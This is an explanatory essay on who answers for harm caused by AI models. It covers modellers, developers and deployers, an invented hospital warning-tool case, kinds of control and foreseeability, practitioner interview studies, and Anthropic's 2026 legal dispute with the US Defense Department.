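# Who answers for harm from AI: the accountability of data scientists and modellers

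## Who builds, who deploys and what it means to answer for harm

An AI model is software that turns information about a case into a prediction, a score or some other output, using patterns that a computer has extracted from earlier cases. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to spot patients at risk. When a model contributes to a wrongful refusal or a death, it is often hard to say who should explain what happened and who should pay. The people who built the model did not write a rule for every case, so they cannot be sure what it will do with a new one, and they seldom decide where it is used. The people who use it may have little idea how it works. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued for decades about how to divide responsibility between these groups.

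The word "developer" often covers both a person and the company that employs them, which confuses the question of who answers for harm. A *modeller* is a person: a data scientist, statistician or machine-learning engineer who designs, trains or tests a model. A *developer* is the organisation that makes a model or AI system and releases or sells it. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and a *user* is someone who works with the output. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer. The person affected may never touch the system. *Appendix A* of the framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, makes this point in its list of the people involved in AI.

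Developers usually rely on other suppliers. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) mention free software libraries, rented cloud computing and training data that several organisations may have gathered. They think it infeasible to document every decision along the way that could affect safety. The series of organisations behind a working system is its *AI supply chain*.

### An invented hospital case

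In this invented case, a modeller at a software company trains a tool that warns nurses when a hospital patient is getting worse. It catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. The company tests it in a hospital where 10% of patients deteriorate. A second hospital buys it for wards where only 2% do, and drops its plan to test the tool on its own patients first. Its nurses find that most warnings are false and learn to ignore them. Eventually they ignore a true one, and the patient dies.

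This can happen without anything in the tool breaking. In the first hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate. The tool flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 warnings are right, or 47%. In the second hospital, 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate. The tool flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, so 16 of its 114 warnings are right, or 14%. The second hospital gets fewer warnings per patient, but a much smaller share of them are right. These figures assume that the tool's two error rates are the same in both hospitals, which may not be true in practice.

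The nurses' reaction has a real precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that the machine gave many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so she didn't notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

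### The life of a model, and who decides

A model passes through roughly eight stages, and the power to decide moves from one group to another. NIST sets out tasks for each part of the life cycle. The groups usually divide the decisions roughly as follows.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to predict | Which measurable outcome will stand for the goal | Managers and modellers, by negotiation |
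| Gathering data | Which records to use and how to clean them | Modellers and data engineers, with advice from experts in the field |
| Training | The type of model and its settings | Modellers |
| Testing | Which patients or customers to test on, and which errors to count | Modellers, sometimes with separate testers |
| Release | Whether to sell the model, and with what instructions | The developer's management |
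| Integration | How the output reaches staff, and which automatic checks to add | Software and machine-learning engineers, at the developer or the deployer |
| Use | Whether to act on a given output | Users, under the deployer's rules |
| Monitoring | What to record, and when to correct or withdraw the system | The deployer's managers and technical staff, sometimes with the developer |

Training is the only row that belongs to modellers alone. Even the seemingly technical choice of what to predict is usually made jointly. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a project at a company that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. One of them worked in the company's data science team for six months. The project manager wanted "better" leads, and the business staff decided that a good lead was one that a particular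 dealer would finance. The data scientists replied that the company had too little data on dealers' decisions to predict that. Business analysts then pointed out that a credit score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team set out to predict which people scored above that threshold. The company knew score ranges for only about a tenth of its leads, the model did little better than chance on cases near the threshold, and the managers halted the project. By then the question had changed several times, and no single person had chosen its final form.

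The choice of target matters for blame because a bad one can do harm that no later test will reveal. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, both the training and test records contain that bias, and the model scores well by reproducing it. Similarly, in a hospital, "getting worse" could mean a transfer to intensive care or a specified change in blood pressure, and a tool built to predict one may miss patients who experience the other.

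The people with authority over a project also tend to be absent while the model is being built. *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (2020) surveyed 183 IBM employees who followed the company's internal discussions of data science. Managers took a large part in the initial plan and in evaluating and communicating the results, but very little in preparing the data or building the model. Engineers and analysts showed the opposite pattern. The teams also seemed to write little down while deciding how to turn raw data into the quantities a model learns from. The respondents were volunteers from one firm in 2019, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Where it does, the manager who must later explain the model did not see the choices being made and may find no record of them.

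Independent review would help most during testing. NIST's *Audience* (2023), another part of the same framework, which NIST is now revising, treats separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it as best practice. Management is then responsible for approving release, at least officially. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) cites earlier research in which informal "compliance champions", with few resources and no formal authority, did the daily work of matching legal requirements to technical ones.

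After that, the model commonly passes from the modeller to someone else. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about how a prototype becomes a working product. Modellers typically build prototypes in notebooks, interactive documents that mix code with charts and comments, and check the results as they go. Nobody watches each step of a working product, so engineers have to build automatic safeguards, such as checks on incoming data and alerts when predictions go wrong. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt", though 13 interviews cannot show how often it is never done. The interviews do show that a model's safety in use depends partly on work done after the prototype, often by someone other than the person who trained it.

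### Accountability: who can demand an explanation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Bovens, defines *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a professional association or even a journalist. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but writers on AI have widely adopted his definition. It is narrower than the ordinary use of the word, which can mean almost anything good about an institution.

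The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes its model's test results is being transparent, and a forum may need those results, but publication alone does not bring the company before anyone who can question it. Consulting patients before buying a system is not accountability either, because accountability concerns past conduct. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not actually impose them. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens keeps them, arguing that without the possibility of consequences an actor is merely supplying information.

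The definition leaves open who fills each role when it is applied to AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) follows an earlier adaptation in which the makers and users of a system are among the actors and regulators are one of the forums. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) looks at people affected by AI who claim the role of forum by demanding explanations or remedies from whoever designed or deployed it. The organisations they confront may comply, deflect or refuse outright.

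A modeller's accountability depends heavily on which forum is demanding it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, separates an employee's contractual accountability to an employer from accountability to the people one has harmed. An institution can do well on one and badly on the other. Lechterman cites a study that found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The modeller in the hospital case is in much the same position. The modeller's manager can demand reasons for a late delivery and punish them for it. The dead patient's family can question the hospital, but has no obvious way to question the modeller.

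### Four meanings of "responsible"

Accountability settles who must explain themselves to whom, but not what anyone is responsible for or in what sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), by Porter, Ryan and colleagues, mostly at the University of York, analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a death. The paper gives "is responsible for" four meanings, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

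*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the occurrence. The York group counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the hospital case, the tool's rate of false alarms, the dropped trial and the ignored warning all meet this test. The modeller, the second hospital's managers, the nurses and the tool itself are therefore all causes of the death. This settles very little about blame, though people often take "cause" to imply it. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that investigators of patient-safety incidents should avoid the word because of its association with blame.

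*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties attached to a position. Porter and colleagues propose that these duties be clear, suited to the setting, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An employer assigns the role badly by telling an engineer to deliver on time when that would mean delivering something unsafe. It is also doubtful that nurses on a busy ward can treat every warning as urgent when six out of seven are false.

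*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. In a typical negligence claim in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to cover. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable. An employer, for instance, may have to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness.

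*Moral responsibility* means being a fit target of praise or blame. Besides being a cause, the person has to meet two conditions, which do most of the work in arguments about modellers:

- The *control condition*: the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome.
- The *knowledge condition*: the person knew, or should have known, what their act might lead to.

(The Stanford entry lists freedom to choose as a separate condition. The York group includes it in control, so a person acting under duress fails the control condition.) When a person meets both conditions, it is reasonable to ask for their reasons. On the York account, they deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. The group calls deserving blame in this sense "moral accountability", which is easily confused with the relationship that Bovens describes. The two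 differ because a modeller can deserve blame when no forum exists to deliver it, and can also face a forum and be cleared.

None of the four meanings fully covers *answerability*, which means owing an explanation, and perhaps an apology or repair, whether or not one is to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe this without being responsible. Lechterman describes a prominent view that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held that responsibility is sufficient to justify demanding an account from someone, but not necessary, as when the harm comes from their subordinate, pet or technology. Her view seems better for explanations and repair. The owner of a dog that bites a child owes the parents some explanation or repair, even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the lead broke. The stricter view is easier to defend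 for punishment.

### The modeller's usual excuse

When a model does harm, its builders commonly reply that they did not decide how others would use it and could not have known that the harm would happen. This reply is old. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1995 article on computer systems whose creators complained that they lacked control over how people used them. The first claim denies the control condition for moral responsibility, and the second denies the knowledge condition. If either claim is true of a particular harm, the modeller is not morally responsible for it.

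This view has some merit. The designers of an automated system decide in advance how it will treat people, and they rarely see the effects, which may come years later. In the hospital case, the modeller had no say in the purchase and did not cancel the trial.

But several occurrences usually lead up to a death, and an excuse covers only those it fits. Porter and colleagues show this with an invented case. A crewless cargo ship loses contact with its operator on shore and switches to steering itself. Salt covers its cameras, its software fails to identify another vessel in time, and the collision kills members of the other crew. The operator is not to blame for failing to send a steering signal, because the connection was dead. But if the operator could have warned the other crew and did not, the dead connection does not excuse that failure. The ship's owner could probably have foreseen what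 neglecting the cameras might lead to.

The modeller's excuse is also only partly valid. It covers the cancelled trial but not the rate of false alarms, which depends on how readily the tool gives a warning, a setting that modellers normally choose. Nor can the modeller claim ignorance of how common deterioration was among the patients in the company's own test. Simply saying "we could not have known" does not settle whether they should have expected the tool to be sold to much quieter wards.

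Modellers are not the only people who can use this excuse. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument that clinicians cannot be fully accountable for decisions they make with the help of an opaque system, because they lack control over the decision and awareness of its consequences. The nurses could make the same argument, and the second hospital's managers could say that they relied on the company's figures. If all these excuses were valid, nobody would be to blame for the patient's death, a situation philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

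A good excuse removes only blame, so the software company may still have to pay. The modeller may still owe the family, or an inquiry, an explanation of which patients the tool was tested on and why it gives warnings as readily as it does, because the modeller may be the only person who can explain this.

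## Control: what modellers decide and what passes out of their hands

A modeller's claim to have had no control can be true of one decision and false of another, because people control a model in several ways and at different times. Four kinds of control matter here:

- *Control over design* is the power to choose what the model predicts, what it learns from and how it behaves.
- *Control over release* is the power to decide who gets the model, if anyone, and with what instructions.
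- *Control over use* is the power to affect what people do with the model once they have it, for example through a contract, a technical limit or monitoring.
- *Control over withdrawal* is the power to correct the model or take it out of service after something goes wrong.

In the invented hospital case, the modeller controlled only the design, but that was a good deal of control, because the choice of setting affected how nurses on a quiet ward would come to treat the tool. Suppose a stricter setting would have caught 70% of deteriorating patients instead of 80%, and wrongly flagged 3% of the others instead of 10%. For every 1,000 patients in the second hospital, the nurses would have had 14 true warnings and about 29 false ones. About 32% of warnings would have been right instead of 14%, and the nurses might have gone on paying attention. But the tool would have missed six of the 20 deteriorating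 patients instead of four.

The company controlled the release, so it could have refused to sell the tool for quiet wards or insisted on a local trial first. How it supplied the tool determines whether it could have stepped in later, once the nurses had begun to ignore the warnings.

### Three ways to supply a model

A developer can build a model for one client and install it on the client's computers. It can instead *host* the model, keeping it on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces. Anyone can then download this *open-weight* model, alter it and run it without the developer's help.

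| Control over | Built for one client | Hosted by the developer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developer, to the client's specification | Developer, with some settings left to customers | Developer at first, then anyone who retrains a copy |
| Release | Developer and client, by agreement | Developer, which can admit customers gradually | Developer, in one decision that covers everybody |
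| Use | Mostly the client, within the contract | Shared: the developer can set terms, watch for breaches and close accounts | Users, within a licence that the developer can seldom enforce |
| Withdrawal | Depends on the contract and on who runs the computers | Developer, at any time | Nobody can recall the copies |

Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website system Drupal, contrasts hosted and open-weight models in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es. A company that hosts a model typically decides who can access it and when to update it. Buytaert is firmly in favour of open weights, but he concedes that a company that has published them cannot withdraw every copy, monitor what people do with them or make sure that its safeguards stay in place.

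The table shows what a developer could do, which may be much more than it does. A term that forbids surveillance has little effect if nobody at the developer looks for surveillance, or if the developer would rather keep the customer. Monitoring also requires a person or program to examine what customers send in, which a hospital may have good reasons to refuse.

Makers who can't withdraw a product may still have some power to repair it. Drupal's makers, like those of an open-weight model, cannot recall it, because people can copy and change it without asking anyone. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. The makers of an open-weight model could similarly publish a warning and a better version. This would help only users who want a safe model, since anyone who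 wants a dangerous one could keep using the old version.

### Where practitioners put the responsibility

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, asked 21 people in Australia who build AI systems how they thought about ethics in their work. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies, on systems that ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis left "ethics" undefined in the interviews because they wanted to hear the practitioners' own idea of it.

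The practitioners shifted much of the responsibility to the law, their employers and their clients. One said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that ethics is "nice to think about". Another called their company highly ethical and cited its motto, but couldn't remember what the letters in it stood for. A third said they would advise a client and refuse to do anything illegal, but that the final decision was the client's.

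They passed more of it on to users and to the machines themselves. One imagined having to defend a medical system that had killed someone, and thought they would argue that the developers had followed a sound process but missed the fault because the system was so complicated.

In between, the practitioners kept some control. They made the technical choices because their clients and managers lacked the knowledge to make them. One admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding what these mean for other people. Another described improving something in an afternoon because there was no time to spend a week on it.

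These accounts come from volunteers in one country, mostly white men, and Orr and Davis did not interview the clients or users who might have told a different story. People also have an interest in playing down their own responsibility, so the volunteers are more convincing when they accept responsibility than when they assign it to others.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found a similar habit among 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. These interviewees worked at different points in the supply chain, and nearly all of them acknowledged possible harms but placed responsibility for addressing them elsewhere in the chain.

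A researcher who had devised a general method for optimising models thought it gave people no new ways to abuse machine learning. An engineer who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework, because others had built it. The engineer also did not expect to deal with biased translations, and saw the client who deployed the service as having final responsibility. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients worked much closer to users, but was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the customers. Widder and Nafus say that such remarks felt like statements of fact rather than excuses.

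They trace the habit to *modularity*, building software from self-contained parts so that each engineer can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. This is a sensible way to write software, but engineers who work this way also learn to treat whatever lies outside their part as somebody else's concern. Ruster's 2025 review of the research, *Responsible AI Practices*, also lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible work, along with limited power to act, the belief that technology is neutral, and organisational culture.

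Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 engineers were men, so the interviews cannot show how common the habit is. But it appeared at every stage from research to finished product, which makes it hard to attribute to one kind of job.

A larger study suggests that the habit has practical effects. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations that make, sell or use services based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The group included engineers, lawyers, designers, product managers and a few users. The study was about trust, but responsibility also came up. Some people wrongly believed that a colleague or another company had already carried out a safety-related task, and they designed the next component on that basis. One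 product manager described people trusting that a problem is "someone else's problem down the line", so that nobody ever deals with it.

The same thing happened between companies. An employee who helped customers try early versions of a service said that every tester ought to hear about its limits. The sessions were too short for that, so the supplier trusted the customer to explain them. Balayn and colleagues studied only a few supply chains, mostly serving heavily regulated industries, and interviewed nobody from the companies that train the underlying models. Those companies may well see things differently, but the failure the product manager described can happen whenever two parties each think the other has done the check.

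Often an upstream engineer and a client could each have done something to prevent harm, even though neither could have done everything. If the engineer says that only the client can prevent harm, and the client says that only the engineer understands the model, they cannot both be right. Widder and Nafus suggest that engineers ask what their work makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. That question is also better for judging blame, because the control condition does not require that a person could have guaranteed a good outcome.

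### The modeller's share and the employer's

Most of the powers in the table belong to organisations, and an employed modeller exercises few of them. One of the practitioners in Australia said that someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Release usually needs several people's approval. An engineer interviewed by Balayn and colleagues had to persuade a product manager of the model's quality and then submit it to a governance board. Modellers have even less say over withdrawal. One of the engineers in the supply-chain interviews learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of the team's large contracts on ethical grounds. The engineer agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

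Modellers do have some influence over release and use, though, mostly through design. Widder and Nafus describe a team that supplied software for detecting whether a picture contains a face. The team removed the parts that would have made it too easy to turn this into face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Anyone with enough skill could still train a recognition model, but only by doing the work themselves. A manager's decision about customers could not have had quite the same effect, because the obstacle went to every user along with the software.

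Another engineer looked through video that a client had sent for training a model. The client called the project "object tracking". The objects were garment workers, on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and the engineer realised that the system would record a worker who was resting as doing nothing. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Nobody on the team had the authority to reject the client, yet in practice they did. (Whether employees should have to resort to this, and what happens to those who refuse openly, is a question about workplaces more than about control.)

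Modellers also control much of what their managers know about a model. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees said that senior executives do not understand the models that their data scientists produce. An executive who approves a release therefore relies on the modeller's account of the model's weaknesses. If the modeller leaves out that the hospital tool was tested only where one patient in ten deteriorated, the executive has the formal power to stop the sale but no reason to use it, and the modeller bears some of the responsibility for the release. If the account was complete and the executive still sold the tool to wards where fewer patients deteriorate, the responsibility stays with the executive.

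People who publish their own work, such as academics and many open-source contributors, control release as well as design, so the division between modeller and employer disappears. Ruster quotes a 1947 letter in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener said he did not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people. Wiener concluded that he therefore had a serious responsibility in deciding whom to tell about new scientific ideas, and he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". A university researcher deciding whether to post a model online can make that choice alone, which a modeller at a company rarely can, and so is less able to shift responsibility to an employer.

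### The toolmaker's argument

One of the Australian practitioners compared building AI to building guns. If a soldier shoots someone with a gun you made, the practitioner said, you "just did your job and you made the tool". An engineer in the supply-chain interviews drew a comparison one step further from the harm, to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. Because the equipment maker did not make the gun, they cannot see how to prevent the harm.

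Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The maker produced a tool that people can use well or badly.
2. Someone else freely chose to use it badly.
3. The maker could not prevent that choice.
4. People are morally responsible only for what they could have prevented.
5. So the maker is not morally responsible for the harm.

Step 1, that a thing can be put to good or bad use, is true of nearly everything, so it proves little. A kitchen knife and a landmine both fit that description, but their designers made very different uses likely. The important factor is how far the design favours harmful use, which the designer controls.

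Step 2 establishes that the user is responsible, but the maker can also be responsible, because one person's responsibility does not leave less for others. If somebody leaves a loaded gun in a playground and a teenager deliberately fires it at another teenager, both the shooter and the person who left the gun have done something seriously wrong.

The main problem is that "could not prevent that choice" in step 3 is ambiguous. It may mean that the maker could do nothing at the moment of use, which is usually true. But step 4 applies only if the maker could never have done anything that would have made a difference. This is often false, because the maker chose the design and perhaps the customer.

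Step 4 is also a little too strict. Someone who could not have prevented a harm may still have been able to make it rarer or less severe, as the face-detection team did. The remark about just doing one's job, in the gun comparison, is a claim about obedience and needs a separate defence, because an employee can follow instructions and still have plenty of control.

The argument may still succeed in particular cases, and it is strongest for a **general software library**, which is ready-made code that other programmers build into their own work. If a library speeds up the arithmetic used in training models, it helps both fraudsters and cancer researchers, and no change to the arithmetic would hinder one group without hindering the other. The library's developers do not know who uses it and cannot choose between users. Widder and Nafus object that a person who makes machine learning more efficient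 also makes harmful machine learning more efficient. They are right about cause and effect, but this is a weak reason to blame developers who could not have reduced the harm without giving up the benefit.

Developers of general-purpose libraries still answer for some things. Buytaert argues that the owner of a Drupal site is responsible for using it to run a fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws. A library also stops being general-purpose once its developers add a ready-made component for identifying people in a crowd, and they can then no longer defend it as neutral arithmetic.

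The argument is weakest when a company sells a face recognition system to one police force, because the company knows the buyer and the purpose. Suppose the system compares a suspect's picture with 100,000 stored photographs and, at one setting, wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A search for someone who is not in the collection will then return about ten innocent people. At a setting that produces one false match per million comparisons, only about one such search in ten will return anyone, though the system will also miss more people who are in the collection. Whoever chooses the setting therefore strongly influences how many innocent people come to an officer's attention.

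If an officer arrests one of those ten people without checking further, the officer has made a free choice, so step 2 holds. Step 3 fails because the company could have chosen the stricter setting, shown officers how unreliable a single match is, or made the contract require other evidence. If it left the setting adjustable and explained it properly, more control passed to the force. The company has a much better excuse if officers breach the contract by secretly using the system to identify people at a lawful protest, and a better one still if it had asked for search records that would have exposed this.

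Unlike the company, the modellers may have had no part in choosing the buyer or writing the contract. They could still measure how often the system makes false matches for different groups and tell their managers plainly what they found.

An **open-weight language model** is harder to judge. Like the library, it has many uses and unknown users. A fraudster might download one, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it to write convincing letters to pensioners. The developer can do nothing by then, so step 3 is true on the day of the fraud. But the developer knew it would lose this control when it published the weights. Before publishing, it could have tested what the model could do in a fraudster's hands, removed some material from the training data, or hosted the model for some months to see how people misused it.

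A licence that forbids fraud is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit it. Licences may have more effect on businesses with lawyers and reputations to protect. Widder and Nafus mention the Ethical Source movement, whose supporters write restrictions on harmful uses into software licences but accept that this gives them only partial control.

How much the decision to release mattered also depends on what else the fraudster could have used. If a dozen equally good models were already available, withholding this one would probably have changed nothing for the pensioners. That gives the developer a reasonable defence, though a different one from the toolmaker's argument. It is weaker than it looks if every developer of a comparable model can use it by pointing to the others. If this was the first model good enough for the fraud, the developer had real control over whether the fraud became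 possible.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert argues that when AI causes harm, people should answer for the decisions they controlled. A model may produce a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if people have given the surrounding software permission to run it. On this view, the model's developer is responsible for training, testing and release; the company that builds a product is responsible for what the product can do without a person's approval; and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert thinks rules for AI should divide responsibility in the same way, as they do on the roads: manufacturers have to meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many US states a bar may be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

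The principle fits the control condition and deals sensibly with the hospital case. Under it, the modeller is responsible for the warning setting, the company for the sale and the second hospital for cancelling the trial. No one can escape responsibility by showing that someone else had more control.

The objection to holding a company answerable only for what it could control at the time is that this rewards it for giving up control. Two companies might host similar models, each with customers who attempt 100 frauds. One monitors its customers and stops 90 of the frauds. The other monitors no one, and all 100 succeed. Under this rule, the careful company answers for the ten frauds it missed and the careless one for none. A company that publishes its weights is in an even better position, because it can never again be accused of failing to close an account.

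A fairly good reply is that the company controls whether it gives up control. We blame a drunk driver for having set off, even though the driver may have been unable to steer at the moment of the crash. In the same way, a developer can answer for publishing weights, or for running a service without monitoring, even though it could do nothing on the day of the harm. Buytaert's version already includes part of this reply, because Buytaert counts release among the developer's decisions and accepts that it could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

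So the principle should be that people answer both for the control they had and for control they could reasonably have kept or acquired. What is reasonable depends on resources, since a multinational company can afford to monitor its customers and a student who posts a model online cannot. One of the engineers that Widder and Nafus interviewed made much the same distinction, saying that big companies with plenty of resources must be held responsible for unintended effects. Oversight also gets harder as a company grows. Another engineer knew all the current clients of a software framework, but expected that with 10,000 of them nobody would be able to keep track of what each was doing. That would be true, but the company would have caused the problem by choosing to grow in that way without paying for more oversight.

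Developers can also have honest reasons for giving up control. Public weights let outsiders inspect a model and let organisations run it on their own computers without depending on a handful of suppliers. Buytaert also argues that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. A developer that publishes weights for these reasons, after careful testing, has acted differently from one that publishes them to avoid trouble, but both have lost the same control. Distinguishing between them therefore requires considering what each had reason to expect when it published, which is a matter of knowledge.

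For the same reason, Buytaert's proposed test for governments settles only part of the question. Under the test, a government should block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic harm means mass deaths or something comparable, and explicitly excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. That may be a sensible limit on state power, but it does not follow that a developer is blameless for every fraud it was free to make easier.

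The objection has much less force against modellers than against their employers. An employed modeller seldom decides whether to host a model or publish it, and so cannot escape blame by giving that power away. But modellers can face a smaller version of the temptation. The technical lead in the virtual-reality company said that having programme managers deal with customers made it possible to "turn a blind eye" to some social aspects of the work. An engineer who arranges never to hear about customers also gives up the chance to change the design in response to what they do. Other engineers wanted to know more about how their work was used. One asked to be told where people were using their software and for what purpose. An employer who refuses to say denies that engineer a kind of control that the company could easily provide.

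### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 shows that a company can also pay heavily for keeping control. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described extensive use of Claude by US defence agencies for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. ("Department of War" is the current administration's name for the Defense Department.)

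Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion that gives the chronology. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

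Anthropic's stated reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that under her ruling the department could reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company. On 25 September an appeals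 court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

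The dispute bears on the toolmaker's argument, although neither court was deciding who would be to blame if Claude helped to kill the wrong person. Anthropic had some control over these two uses because it could refuse to agree to them. If it had accepted the new term, the department would have gained most of that control, and therefore most of the responsibility, but Anthropic could not have claimed that it never had any control. Refusing the two uses also does not settle what Anthropic is responsible for in the uses it allowed.

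The appeals court's majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. Any deployer might share this worry, including a hospital that relies on a hosted warning tool its supplier could switch off overnight. Smaller changes matter too. Three developers interviewed by Balayn and colleagues continually distrusted services based on language models because an update could make them worse at any time. Withdrawing or altering a model can prevent misuse, but it can also cause harm, so a developer that keeps this power takes on some responsibility for using it carefully and giving fair warning to people who depend on the model.

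A cabinet secretary and a chief executive did the bargaining. A modeller who had helped to train Claude could have told Amodei how often it made mistakes identifying targets, and that might have influenced his answer, but the modeller could not have accepted or refused the department's terms for the company.

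## Foreseeability: what modellers can be expected to know

A modeller who chose the setting that led to a patient's death is to blame for it only if they knew, or should have known, what that setting might lead to. Harm is *foreseeable* to someone if a competent person in the same position, taking reasonable care, would have thought it likely enough to guard against. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. In the invented hospital case, many people could have predicted that nurses would start ignoring a tool that was usually wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that a nurse would ignore one true warning on one particular night.

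It helps to separate three things that a modeller might try to foresee:

- A *particular error* is a wrong output about one case, such as a missing warning for the patient in bed 12.
- A *kind of failure* is a pattern of errors that appears under certain conditions, such as a flood of false warnings on quiet wards.
- A *kind of misuse* is a harmful way of using the output that the tool was not built for, such as cutting the night staff on any ward where it gives few warnings.

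Modellers can almost never predict a particular error, because if they could they would correct it. But they can often estimate how common a kind of failure will be by testing the model under the right conditions. Misuse depends on what people want, so modellers learn more about it from their customers and the history of similar products than from the model. When a developer says after an accident that nobody could have predicted it, they are usually right about the particular error, but the kind of failure may have been predictable.

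### Where surprises come from

Some surprises come from the model's complexity. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can work out what it will do with a new case by reading them. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, thinks it unlikely that even the makers of a self-driving car could know exactly why it hit a pedestrian. But this opacity is much less of an obstacle to predicting how often a model will fail. A modeller can run an opaque model on 10,000 cases and count the mistakes without understanding why any of them happened.

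A model can also meet a population unlike the one it was tested on, as the hospital tool did. A subtler problem arises when a model affects the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital counts a patient as having a suspected infection once a doctor has ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If the model gives a warning and the doctor orders both as a precaution, the hospital's records make the warning look correct. Conversely, if a true warning leads to early treatment and the patient never gets worse, the hospital records the warning as false. A modeller who knows how the hospital keeps its records can foresee both distortions, though their size is harder to predict.

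Larger language models can sometimes do things that smaller models of the same design cannot. A developer cannot list these abilities before training the larger model, and tests on the smaller one will not reveal them. But the developer knows that such abilities may appear, so it has good reason to test the larger model once it is trained.

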